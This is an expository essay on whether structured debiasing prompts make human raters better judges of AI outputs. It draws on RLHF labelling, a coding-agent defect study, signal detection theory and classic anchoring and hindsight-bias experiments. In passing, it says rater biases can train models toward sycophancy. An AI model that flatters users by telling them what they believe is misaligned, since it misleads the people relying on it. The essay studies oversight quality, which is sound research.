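# Can structured debiasing prompts make human overseers better judges of AI outputs?

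## What it means to judge AI outputs better

An overseer, or rater, is a person who judges the outputs of an AI system, either to produce training data or to decide whether somebody can rely on an output. Overseers make systematic errors, such as trusting a fluent answer too readily or stopping their search once they have found a reason to agree. A structured debiasing prompt is a fixed question or instruction that the overseer reads when judging an output, meant to counter a known bias. The idea comes from psychology experiments of the 1980s, most of which did not involve computers. Few researchers have tried it on people who judge AI outputs.

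A prompt that makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject more bad outputs, but also more good ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on factors unrelated to the prompt.

### The overseer's two jobs

Preference labelling means choosing the better of two or more outputs from a model. Suppose a user has asked whether ibuprofen is safe alongside lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Answer A is four smooth paragraphs long and concludes that the combination is fine. Answer B is two sentences long: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, strain the kidneys, so the user should ask a pharmacist first. B is the better answer, but the rater has to choose with no medical training and perhaps forty more pairs to label that morning.

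The developer collects many thousands of such choices and uses them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will favour. Those predictions are then used to train the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters keep choosing answers like A, the model learns to write answers like A. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that training pushes the AI towards whatever raters endorse, and that people endorse things they would take back after more thought. Working conditions may make this problem worse. Most labels come from paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesises that what they notice, tolerate or reject changes with their working conditions.

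The other job is checking, which means deciding whether to accept work that the overseer did not produce and often could not have produced. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people and an AI coding agent. Each participant worked through six small Python tasks, such as reconciling a member's charges into a running total while keeping approved, refunded and cancelled amounts apart. The agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, run it, test it, ask the agent about it or change it. In a third of the tasks, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants knew from their instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

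Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these groups had only six and seven people. This fits the guess that checking gets harder the further the work is beyond what the checker could have written.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. In one such method, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Shah and colleagues expect oversight to become harder as the gap in ability widens, and they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. A well-worded question is appealing largely because it takes almost no effort to add to any of these methods.

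### Three biases and how they spoil a verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine says and to neglect evidence against it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 experiments on this bias and distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation without verifying it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Participants in the coding tasks could make either error, by accepting the agent's code without verifying it or by taking a passing check as a sign that nothing was wrong. Good performance strengthens the bias because people stop checking systems that are usually right. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, one of whom described inspecting the work at first and then deciding, "I can offload this. Let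 it do it."

Automation bias does not explain all 43 failures, though. Some participants ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A prompt to check more carefully may do little for people who do not know what to look for.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. A rater who has taken ibuprofen with lisinopril for years and felt fine will find the reassuring answer more sensible, and will look for support in its four paragraphs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found direct evidence of something similar in teams that answered quiz questions with two AI systems to consult. When one system backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time. A human judge who already has a view can treat a second opinion as support for it. In preference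 labelling, this may produce models that flatter. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters who endorse answers matching their own beliefs could be teaching reward models to favour sycophancy, though they classify this as egocentric bias, which is closely related.

Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on later judgement. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes the best-known demonstration, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune produce a number that obviously had no bearing on the question they were about to answer. They judged whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. Those who had seen 65 guessed 45% on average, and those who had seen 10 guessed 25%.

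An AI output is a much more credible anchor than a number spun on a wheel. Suppose a model estimates that a building project will take 14 weeks. An overseer who would have estimated 25 without help now estimates 17, and approves the plan because the two figures are close enough. The overseer has done some independent thinking, but the output has still lowered their estimate by eight weeks and led them to approve the plan. In preference labelling, the answer a rater reads first could similarly affect how they read the other one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists anchoring among the reasons people's expressed preferences can differ from the ones they hold.

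Raters also make cruder mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including mistaking length for helpfulness and preferring fluent answers that are wrong. Both errors would have favored Answer A. A bad label probably has several of these causes, and a prompt aimed at one doesn't address the others.

### What a structured debiasing prompt is

Here, a prompt is text that a person reads and has to respond to, although in most writing about AI the word means text that a person types to a model.

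A consider-the-opposite prompt is an instruction to find reasons why one's current judgement might be wrong. For preference labelling, it could read: "Before you submit, write down two reasons why the answer you prefer might be the worse one." The name goes back to *Considering the opposite* by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984). They argued that several biases in judging people and social issues have one source, the failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs.

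A counterfactual prompt is a question about what would follow, or how someone would judge, if a stated fact were different. For example, a prompt aimed at the influence of length could be "If answer A were only two sentences long, would you still prefer it?" In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried a version on people reviewing step-by-step plans that an AI had written for writing tasks. Participants picked the step they thought most critical and then answered "What happens if this step fails or changes?" in a few words. Cognitive forcing is a broader term for any step that makes people think before they can accept AI advice, such as giving their own answer first.

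An accountability prompt tells raters that they will have to justify their judgement to someone: "After this batch you will explain two of your choices, which we will pick at random, to a senior reviewer." Many studies include a weaker form as a routine part of their instructions. Ghosh and colleagues told participants, "Your performance will be reviewed based on the correctness and quality of the feedback." Every group read that line, including the group with no other prompt, so the experiment cannot isolate the line's effect.

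Several neighbouring measures are easy to confuse with these prompts:

- Debiasing training takes place beforehand. It teaches people about a bias and leaves them to remember the lesson when it matters.
- Pay incentives reward accuracy without any advice on how to reach it.
- A warning names the bias and gives the rater nothing particular to do about it.
- Instructions to the AI, such as telling a model to criticise its own draft, change the output that the overseer sees. The overseer's way of judging stays as it was.

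Some evidence from older psychology supports distinguishing debiasing prompts from warnings and incentives. Mussweiler and colleagues report earlier experiments in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the distortion, even one that gave its direction, reduced anchoring. Their explanation is that the anchor has already filled the judge's mind with facts that fit it, so somebody who tries harder or knows about the danger is still working from those facts. A prompt that makes the judge produce facts against the anchor at least acts on the supposed cause. The anchoring experiments cannot show whether this holds for a rater comparing two chatbot answers.

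### Two ways to be wrong

In the simplest checking task, each output is either right or wrong and the overseer either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible results.

| | The output is wrong | The output is right |
|---|---|---|
| The rater rejects it | Hit | False rejection (false alarm) |
| The rater accepts it | Missed error | Correct acceptance |

In most research on human judgement of AI, over-reliance means missed errors and under-reliance means false rejections, but the exact definitions vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where the person started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. Someone who starts with a wrong answer and agrees with a wrong AI has over-relied under the broad definition, but under the narrow one the case is not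 evidence about reliance either way. The same behaviour could therefore produce different over-reliance rates in the two papers.

False rejections are common too, although missed errors get most of the attention because they are what people fear from AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the quiz teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger tilt toward false rejections in ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfake videos. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, but kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. The results of the coding experiment were nearly the reverse. A plausible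 reason is that the people in these disagreements had their own answers to defend, whereas the programmers were looking at finished code and had nothing to compare it with.

Raters may miss fewer errors because they have become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or simply because they have started to reject more outputs, right and wrong alike. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

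The theory works from a simple picture. Every output leaves the rater with some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs produce more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong answers look excellent and some right ones look odd. The rater rejects whatever produces more doubt than a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average doubt for wrong outputs and the average for right ones. It measures how well the rater tells them apart. The threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off, that is, how much doubt the rater needs before rejecting an output. Both follow from two observable rates:

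d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the rater rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the rater is guessing. A c of 0 puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages, and a positive c means the rater leans towards accepting. For convenience, the formulas assume that doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, which may not hold in a given task.

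If a rater rejects none of the right outputs, z has no finite value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With 0 rejections out of 20, the rate becomes 0.5/21, or 2.4%. Papers also define a hit differently. Berger and colleagues define it as following correct advice, the reverse of the usage here. This leaves d' unchanged but flips the sign of c, so readers need to check each paper's definition before comparing thresholds.

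Berger and colleagues report that people took, on average, 34% of the AI's right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. This gives a d' of roughly 0.43, which is not much better than guessing, though it covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, which are presumably the hard ones.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which outputs are wrong. Code can be checked with tests, but judging fairness requires choosing a standard first, as Langer and colleagues point out. Preference labels are harder still to check, because for many pairs of answers no fact settles which is better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no preference, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion on it. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether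 content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Showing that a debiasing prompt improves preference labels therefore requires an outside standard, such as expert fact-checking or pairs where one answer contains a planted error. Greater agreement among raters wouldn't show improvement, because raters can agree by sharing a bias.

### The share of wrong outputs

In an invented example, raters catch 40% of wrong outputs and reject 5% of right ones before a prompt, then catch 60% and reject 12% after it. (The 40% is realistic, since the programmers' 28 out of 71 is 39%.) A researcher could truthfully report in an abstract that the prompt cut missed errors by a third, without mentioning that it also more than doubled the share of right outputs that raters rejected.

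| | Before the prompt | After the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 40% | 60% |
| Right outputs rejected | 5% | 12% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy if 10% of outputs are wrong | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Accuracy if 50% of outputs are wrong | 67.5% | 74.0% |

Before the prompt, z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645, which gives a d' of 1.39 and a c of 0.95. Afterwards, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.12) is −1.175, which gives a d' of 1.43 and a c of 0.46. Sensitivity (d') hardly changed, while the threshold (c) fell by about half. Raters with the old sensitivity who became strict enough to reject 12% of right outputs would have caught about 59% of the wrong ones, compared with 60% after the prompt. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore strictness, and a supervisor might have produced the same strictness by telling people to reject when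 in doubt.

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the raters miss 60 errors and reject 45 good outputs without the prompt, for a total of 105 mistakes. With the prompt, they miss 40 errors and reject 108 good outputs, for a total of 148, so accuracy falls from 89.5% to 85.2%. If 500 of the 1,000 are wrong and the raters miss errors and reject good outputs at the same rates as before, the prompt reduces mistakes from 325 to 260 and raises accuracy from 67.5% to 74%. This prompt makes the raters less accurate when fewer than about 26% of outputs are wrong, and more accurate above that share.

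Experiments tend to have much higher error rates than overseers meet in practice, because researchers need errors to study how people catch them. Ghosh and colleagues planted an error in three of their five plans. In the coding study, the agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three, counting the defects that the automatic checks exposed. An overseer of a good commercial model may meet an error in one output out of twenty, or in far fewer on easy work. A prompt that raised accuracy in the laboratory could lower it at these error rates, even if people responded to the prompt in the same way.

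Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the catch rates would stay the same. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises monitoring research which finds that people detect a signal less well as it becomes rarer and the longer they watch for it. A 60% catch rate measured in a session full of planted errors may therefore drop in a week when almost every output is fine.

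A study of debiasing prompts therefore has to report missed errors, false rejections and the share of wrong outputs. With all three, a reader can work out sensitivity and threshold and recalculate accuracy for another setting. The drop in missed errors alone doesn't show whether raters got better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones or just rejected more of both. The same problem arises when the overseers are language models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models judged work that came with records of the procedure behind it. Adding the records left their sensitivity essentially the same but shifted their threshold towards rejection, and they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work. The extra strictness brought no benefit because they had already been catching nearly all the planted errors.

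Accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad. When 10% of outputs are wrong, a rater who accepts everything unread catches no errors but still scores 90%, which is higher than the invented raters score before or after the prompt. Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the 10% case, it prevents 20 missed errors per 1,000 outputs and adds 63 false rejections, so it is worth using if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a false rejection. That is easily true for code that moves customers' money, where a false rejection takes up ten minutes of a colleague's time. The lower threshold for rejecting outputs is then worth having, even though nobody has become a better judge. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, a missed error has to be about 35 times as harmful as a false rejection. Plenty of safety-critical work would still meet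 that condition, as long as the people who handle the rejected outputs check them properly.

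## Considering the opposite, and when it backfires

Most of the evidence for consider-the-opposite prompts comes from psychology experiments with students, baseball fans and car mechanics, none of whom were judging AI outputs. The prompt helped in most of those experiments, but in some, asking for too many reasons left people more biased than they would have been without the prompt.

### Why contrary reasons should help

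In the earlier example, an overseer who would otherwise have estimated 25 weeks for a building project said 17 after a model estimated 14. Mussweiler and colleagues explain this kind of pull as a series of fairly sensible steps. The overseer first considers whether 14 weeks could be right by searching their memory for facts that would support it, such as the flat site and the same contractor's early finish last year. Having just used those facts, the overseer recalls them easily, and because people base estimates mainly on what comes to mind easily, the estimate ends up near 14. The overseer also knows that the permit office is slow and that the work would run into winter, but nothing has prompted them to think about either. Asking for reasons why 14 weeks might be wrong brings those facts to mind, and the estimate then rests on both sets of facts.

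Mussweiler and colleagues add that considering the opposite is easier than adjusting a biased estimate. To adjust well, people have to know which way the bias runs and how large it is, whereas they can list contrary reasons as long as they care about accuracy and suspect that something has distorted their judgement.

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a slightly different account from Koehler (1991). When people examine one possibility, they temporarily assume it is true and check how well the evidence fits. Most evidence fits several possibilities, so the fit looks good and they stop there. If Koehler is right, anything that makes people drop the assumption should help, even if it doesn't bring opposing facts to mind.

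### Telling people to be fair works less well

In 1984, Lord and colleagues tested the prompt on two biases, in two experiments with 150 participants in total. The first examined how people treat new evidence on social issues. For example, someone who believes the death penalty deters murder may find flaws in a study that found no deterrence but overlook the same flaws in a study that found some. The second examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. If they suspect a stranger is outgoing, they may ask what she does to liven up a party, and even a shy person can answer that in a way that sounds outgoing.

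In both experiments, Lord and colleagues got some people to consider the opposite through an explicit instruction and others through materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, write that the instruction for judging evidence had participants consider whether they would have had the same opinion of a study's quality if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Lord and colleagues told other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than this appeal to fairness did.

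The comparison helps rule out the explanation that participants guessed what the researcher wanted and went along with it. An instruction to be unbiased makes the researcher's wishes more obvious than a question about a study's methods does, so if participants had only been going along, the instruction should have worked at least as well. It may have had less effect because people already thought they were being fair and couldn't see what to change.

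The 1984 instruction is a counterfactual question, although it gave the consider-the-opposite method its name. People use it to check whether they are holding both sides to the same standard, without having to list reasons. In the ibuprofen example, a rater might read, "Would these four paragraphs seem as careful if they had ended with a warning against the combination?" Many later experiments asked for written reasons instead. Success with one version doesn't guarantee success with the other, and the backfire described below involves lists of reasons.

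### Reasons against a price

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the method outside the laboratory, in German garages and car dealerships. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, said his girlfriend had dented it, and asked an expert whether it was still worth repairing. The 60 experts were 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, all with more than five years in the trade, and they had the car in front of them. The experimenter mentioned to half of them that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks, and to the other half that it should sell for 5,000 marks. He asked whether that was too high or too low, and then what the car was worth.

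Before the final estimate, the experimenter told half of the experts that a friend had called the price too high (or too low, if the experimenter had named the low price) and asked them, "What would you say argues against this price?"

| | Heard 5,000 marks | Heard 2,800 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for reasons | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Asked for reasons against the price | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

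The question removed two-thirds of the gap. With only 15 experts in each group, it is uncertain how large that reduction really was and whether the remaining 347 marks reflect real anchoring. The design is also flawed, because the experts who had to give reasons had just heard that a friend thought the price was too high or too low. Some of them may have moved towards the friend's opinion regardless of the reasons they came up with.

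Mussweiler and colleagues considered a different objection, that the experts had been too polite to contradict a customer until he invited them to. They answered it with a second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the chances of two political events in Germany, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next election. The students first judged whether the chance was above or below 20% or 80%. The researchers told them that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked these numbers, so politeness gave the students no reason to accept them. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none.

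Listing arguments moved estimates in the direction of the arguments, by about the same amount whether the anchor was high or low. Without arguments, students with the high anchor gave estimates 0.76 standard deviations above those of students with the low anchor. When students argued against their anchor, the order reversed, and the high-anchor group's estimates were 0.38 standard deviations below the low-anchor group's. Each group had only ten or eleven people, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests that listing reasons on one side has a separate effect on the estimate, which can be smaller or larger than the bias it is supposed to cancel.

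Considering the opposite can do harm when there is no bias to correct. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that it can distort an accurate judgement. An overseer of a good model usually starts from an accurate judgement, so a prompt that always asks for reasons against the output may make them stricter without making them more accurate.

A much shorter list may be enough. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, in which people compared the chance that a Republican would win the next presidential election with an anchor, the last two digits of their social security number, and then estimated that chance. Writing down one reason that ran against the anchor eliminated its effect. The effect remained when the reason agreed with the anchor, so the benefit didn't come simply from stopping to write something down.

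### Any believable alternative can work

Hirt and Markman questioned whether the alternative people consider has to be the opposite. They studied the explanation bias, in which people who explain why something might happen then think it more likely, even when they know that the researcher chose the outcome arbitrarily. Earlier experiments on this bias had usually offered two outcomes, so explaining a second one meant explaining the opposite of the first, but Hirt and Markman offered three or more.

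In their first study, 307 students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the material showed no link between taking risks and doing well. Some students then explained why a positive link might exist, some explained why a negative link might exist, and the rest explained nothing. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 for no link, students who had explained a positive link averaged 10.1, those who had explained a negative link averaged 5.9, and those who had explained nothing averaged 8.2.

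Other students explained two of the three possibilities. Their averages ran from 8.2 to 8.9, regardless of which two they explained or in what order. This counts against the idea that people simply settle midway between the two, since students who explained "positive" and "none" would then have had higher averages than those who explained "negative" and "none". They weren't more confused than the other students either, since they were as confident and hedged about as often when justifying their answers. Their justifications often mentioned possibilities they had not been asked to explain, which fits Hirt and Markman's view that the second explanation gets people thinking about other outcomes in general.

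The second explanation removed the bias that the first had introduced, but it only brought people back to the level of students who had explained nothing, and those students were also wrong. They saw a positive link in evidence that contained none, presumably because they already thought of firefighting as a job for risk-takers. Raters bring similar assumptions to their work, such as the belief that longer answers are more thorough. A prompt that corrects for the influence of one output may not change these assumptions.

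The second study, with 548 students, tested the two accounts of the mechanism against each other. Students read statistics about two school football teams, Norwood and Medway, and explained a future win by one of them. Some then explained a win by the same team with a different margin, for instance a close Medway win followed by a crushing one. This gave them no reason to think of facts in the other team's favour, and their memory stayed lopsided. Of the relevant facts they recalled, 69% favoured Medway, against 62% among students who had explained nothing. But their predictions were no longer biased towards Medway. At least for this task, people could judge evenly without recalling the missing facts, as long as something had broken their attachment to a single outcome. That result fits Koehler's account better than the one about missing facts. The car experiment gives the missing-facts account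 some support, because the experts who had heard the high price gave lower estimates the more arguments they produced, though that correlation was weak.

Plausibility limited the effect. In the third study, 115 baseball fans read scouting reports on the seven teams in a division and estimated the Montreal Expos' chance of winning it.

| What the fans explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
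|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their own choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team in their first season, and nobody expected them to win. Explaining how they might win had no clear effect on the bias. The fans could probably tell that their explanation was weak, and had no reason to take the alternative seriously.

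An overseer checking code that reconciles a member's charges might be asked, "How might this program be completely wrong?" That possibility is hard to take seriously when the program runs and passes its checks. The question "How might it be right about payments and wrong about refunds?" names an alternative that could easily be true, but whoever writes it must already know that refunds are a likely trouble spot. The quality of the prompt therefore depends on the writer's knowledge of the task.

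### Averaging two guesses by the same person

When the judgement is a number, people can keep their first answer and still benefit from doubting it. Herzog and Hertwig had people estimate a factual quantity, consider how that estimate might be wrong, and then estimate again. The final answer combined the two estimates. The method tries to get from one person some of the benefit of the wisdom of crowds, where the errors of many people partly cancel out.

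The arithmetic is forgiving. Suppose the building project really takes 25 weeks and the overseer's first estimate is 17, which is 8 weeks short. If the second estimate is 40, it misses by 15 weeks and is much worse than the first. Yet the average is 28.5, which misses by only 3.5. In general, if the first estimate misses by e₁ and the second by e₂, the average misses by

(e₁ + e₂) / 2

The average of the two estimates is closer to the truth than the first estimate whenever the second moves towards the truth and doesn't overshoot it by more than three times the first estimate's error. In the example, any second estimate between 17 and 49 weeks improves the result, and one below 17 makes it worse.

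People who simply answer a question again tend to draw on the same memories and repeat most of the same error, so averaging the two answers improves accuracy little. Telling people to assume their first answer was wrong is meant to make them draw on different knowledge for the second. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, reports that this improved accuracy about ten times as much as just making a second estimate, though ten times a very small gain may still be small. Axt and To describe a related method, in which people guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano and then guessed what somebody who disagreed with them would say. Averaging these two guesses gave more accurate answers than averaging their own guess with that of an imagined person who agreed with them.

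Overseers could average their first and second estimates of quantities such as a cost, a delay or the probability that an answer contains an error. This is harder to apply to preference labelling, because a rater who first chooses answer A and then, after some doubt, answer B has nothing to average. On a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", the average would be a weaker preference, which might at least show the developer that the label is uncertain.

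### How dependable the benefit is

Axt and To call considering the opposite or an alternative "a widely successful debiasing strategy", citing individual experiments in which it reduced overconfidence, hindsight bias and anchoring. Published successes can overstate an effect, because it is easier to publish a method that worked than one that didn't. The experiments also differ too much in task and wording to give a single estimate of how much the prompt helps.

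A more recent test found a modest benefit on some measures. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a company's supplier after seeing a high anchor. Those who considered the opposite gave the supplier 5.75 for cost, compared with 6.21 from those who did not, and put their chance of using it again at 68% instead of 74%. Both differences are about a third of a standard deviation and are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. Service ratings did not change reliably. The benefit is much smaller than the two-thirds reduction among the car experts, though the tasks have little in common beyond the anchor.

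### When ten reasons are worse than two

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. The standard remedy is to think of ways things could have gone differently. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that thinking of a few ways works better than thinking of many.

Participants read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The text gives each side some advantages, and few students know who won. In the first experiment, with 56 students, some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They were then asked to list either 2 or 10 thoughts about how the losing side could have won, and to estimate the probability of that outcome. Students who had not learned the outcome, and listed nothing, gave the side they were asked about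 a 55% chance. Students asked for 2 thoughts gave the side they were told had lost a 45% chance, and those asked for 10 gave it 24%. Those asked for 10 listed fewer than 7 on average.

That experiment had no group that knew the outcome and listed nothing, so it couldn't show whether the long list was worse than no list. The second experiment, with 79 students, added that group. This time the students estimated what chance they would have given the actual winner if they had not known the result.

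| Group | Average probability of victory |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, listed 2 ways it could have gone otherwise | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, listed 10 | 68% |

Knowing the outcome raised the estimate by about 10 percentage points, and asking for ten alternatives doubled that increase to about 20. The short list did no harm, but its benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large benefit, so it is better evidence against long lists than for short ones.

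Sanna and colleagues attribute the backfire to how hard it feels to think of reasons. People consider that difficulty as well as the reasons themselves, and if the search is hard, they may conclude that there aren't many reasons. Psychologists call this the ease-of-retrieval effect. Schwarz and others had shown it in 1991 by asking people to recall examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who had to recall 12 examples rated themselves as less assertive than those who had to recall 6, although they had come up with more evidence of being assertive. The pattern reversed when people could blame their difficulty on background music that was supposedly distracting.

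In the war experiment, students found the longer list harder, with a median difficulty rating of 6 out of 7 against 3 for the short one. Students who found the listing harder also tended to see the outcome as more inevitable, with a correlation of 0.78. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools the two groups and so partly reflects the difference between them. The students also rated the difficulty after giving their probability, so their judgement may have influenced the rating.

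Listing many reasons for an alternative may backfire because people draw a conclusion from how hard the reasons were to find. A simpler explanation is that later reasons on a list are usually weaker, and weak reasons make the alternative look less likely. A follow-up paper, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, offers some evidence against the simpler explanation. Participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently, and the long list again increased hindsight bias. It did not do so when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, and their judgements then tended in the opposite direction. Weak reasons should have had the same effect whatever people believed had caused the difficulty, so the result fits better with the idea that people draw a conclusion from the difficulty, and that the conclusion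 depends on what they think caused it.

In the car experiment, more arguments against the high price went with lower estimates. The results may differ because listing arguments freely has a different effect from having to produce a set number. The experimenter in the garage set no quota. The experts gave one to three arguments on average and could stop when they ran out, so few of them would have felt that they had failed. The students had eight or ten blank spaces left when they ran out of obvious ideas.

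Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, provide a little indirect evidence that a short exercise can help. They gave descriptions of four psychology studies to 112 online workers and later to 166 students. Some participants also learned the results, and everyone wrote a reason why a different result might have occurred. Knowing the results produced hardly any hindsight bias. They suggest that writing about the alternative may have removed it, but because every participant did the exercise, there is no way to tell whether the bias would have appeared without it.

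People also differ in how much they gain from considering alternatives. In experiments by Hirt, Kardes and Markman in 2004, the benefit depended on how easy the alternative was to imagine and on the person's need for structure, a preference for clear and settled answers. Munnich and colleagues, who summarise the work, instead call the trait need for cognition, which is a liking for effortful thought. Either way, the people who gained were those who didn't mind leaving a question open. A rater who wants to settle each pair and move on may benefit less, and a large daily quota probably encourages that attitude in everyone.

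### Two flaws or ten in an AI answer

The war experiments were about judging the likelihood of past events, so applying them to overseers is an inference. But an overseer who has just read a confident answer is in much the same position as someone who has just learned how a war ended, because one possibility is now vivid and the others take effort to imagine.

Suppose the rater in the ibuprofen example leans towards answer A, the long and reassuring one, and has to list two flaws in it on the form. The rater easily finds two that matter. A includes no question about how much ibuprofen the user takes or for how long, and no suggestion to check with a pharmacist. The rater thinks there may be more wrong with A, looks at B again, and perhaps changes the label.

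Now suppose the rater must list ten faults. The first two come as before. The third is that the answer is rather long, and the fourth is that one sentence repeats another. After the fifth, the rater struggles to think of more. If the ease-of-retrieval account holds here, the rater takes this difficulty as a sign that the answer has few faults. After what looked like a thorough review, they submit A with more confidence than they had at the start, even though the dangerous conclusion remains.

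Asking for ten flaws could also make raters too harsh. Anyone can find trivial faults in a piece of writing, so listing ten flaws in an answer may be easier than listing ten ways for the Gurkhas to win. A rater who fills the list easily may take its length as a sign that the answer is bad, and reject a good answer over trivial faults. The same request could therefore increase missed errors among raters who find it hard and false rejections among those who find it easy. An experiment would have to record both kinds of mistake to show which effect is larger.

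Another reason to ask for few flaws is that the difficulty of finding them is a useful clue, because a knowledgeable person struggles more to fault a right answer than a wrong one. Overseers asked for two flaws will quickly find two serious ones in a bad answer but not in a good one. If they are asked for ten, almost any answer feels hard to fault, so the difficulty no longer helps them tell good answers from bad. In signal detection terms, the short request might raise sensitivity, while the long one mostly shifts the threshold in a direction that is hard to predict.

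The form should probably also let the rater write "none found". Without that option, a rater facing a correct answer has to invent a flaw, which then becomes a written reason to reject the answer. In preference labelling, asking for one flaw in each answer would avoid pushing the rater towards whichever answer they had not chosen. Based on the follow-up experiment, the form could also say that flaws are hard to spot in an unfamiliar subject, so that raters don't take difficulty finding flaws as a sign that the answer is good. But this might make raters too doubtful, since judgements in that experiment tended to reverse.

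### Knowledge the rater does not have

On either account of how it works, a consider-the-opposite prompt makes people use what they already know. The mechanics could argue against 5,000 marks because they had spent years looking at old cars, and the baseball fans could imagine a Cardinals win because they knew the players. Hirt and Markman also found that explaining an Expos win swayed fans less if they knew more about baseball. So the people who are most misled by explaining one outcome also have the least knowledge to draw on when asked to explain another.

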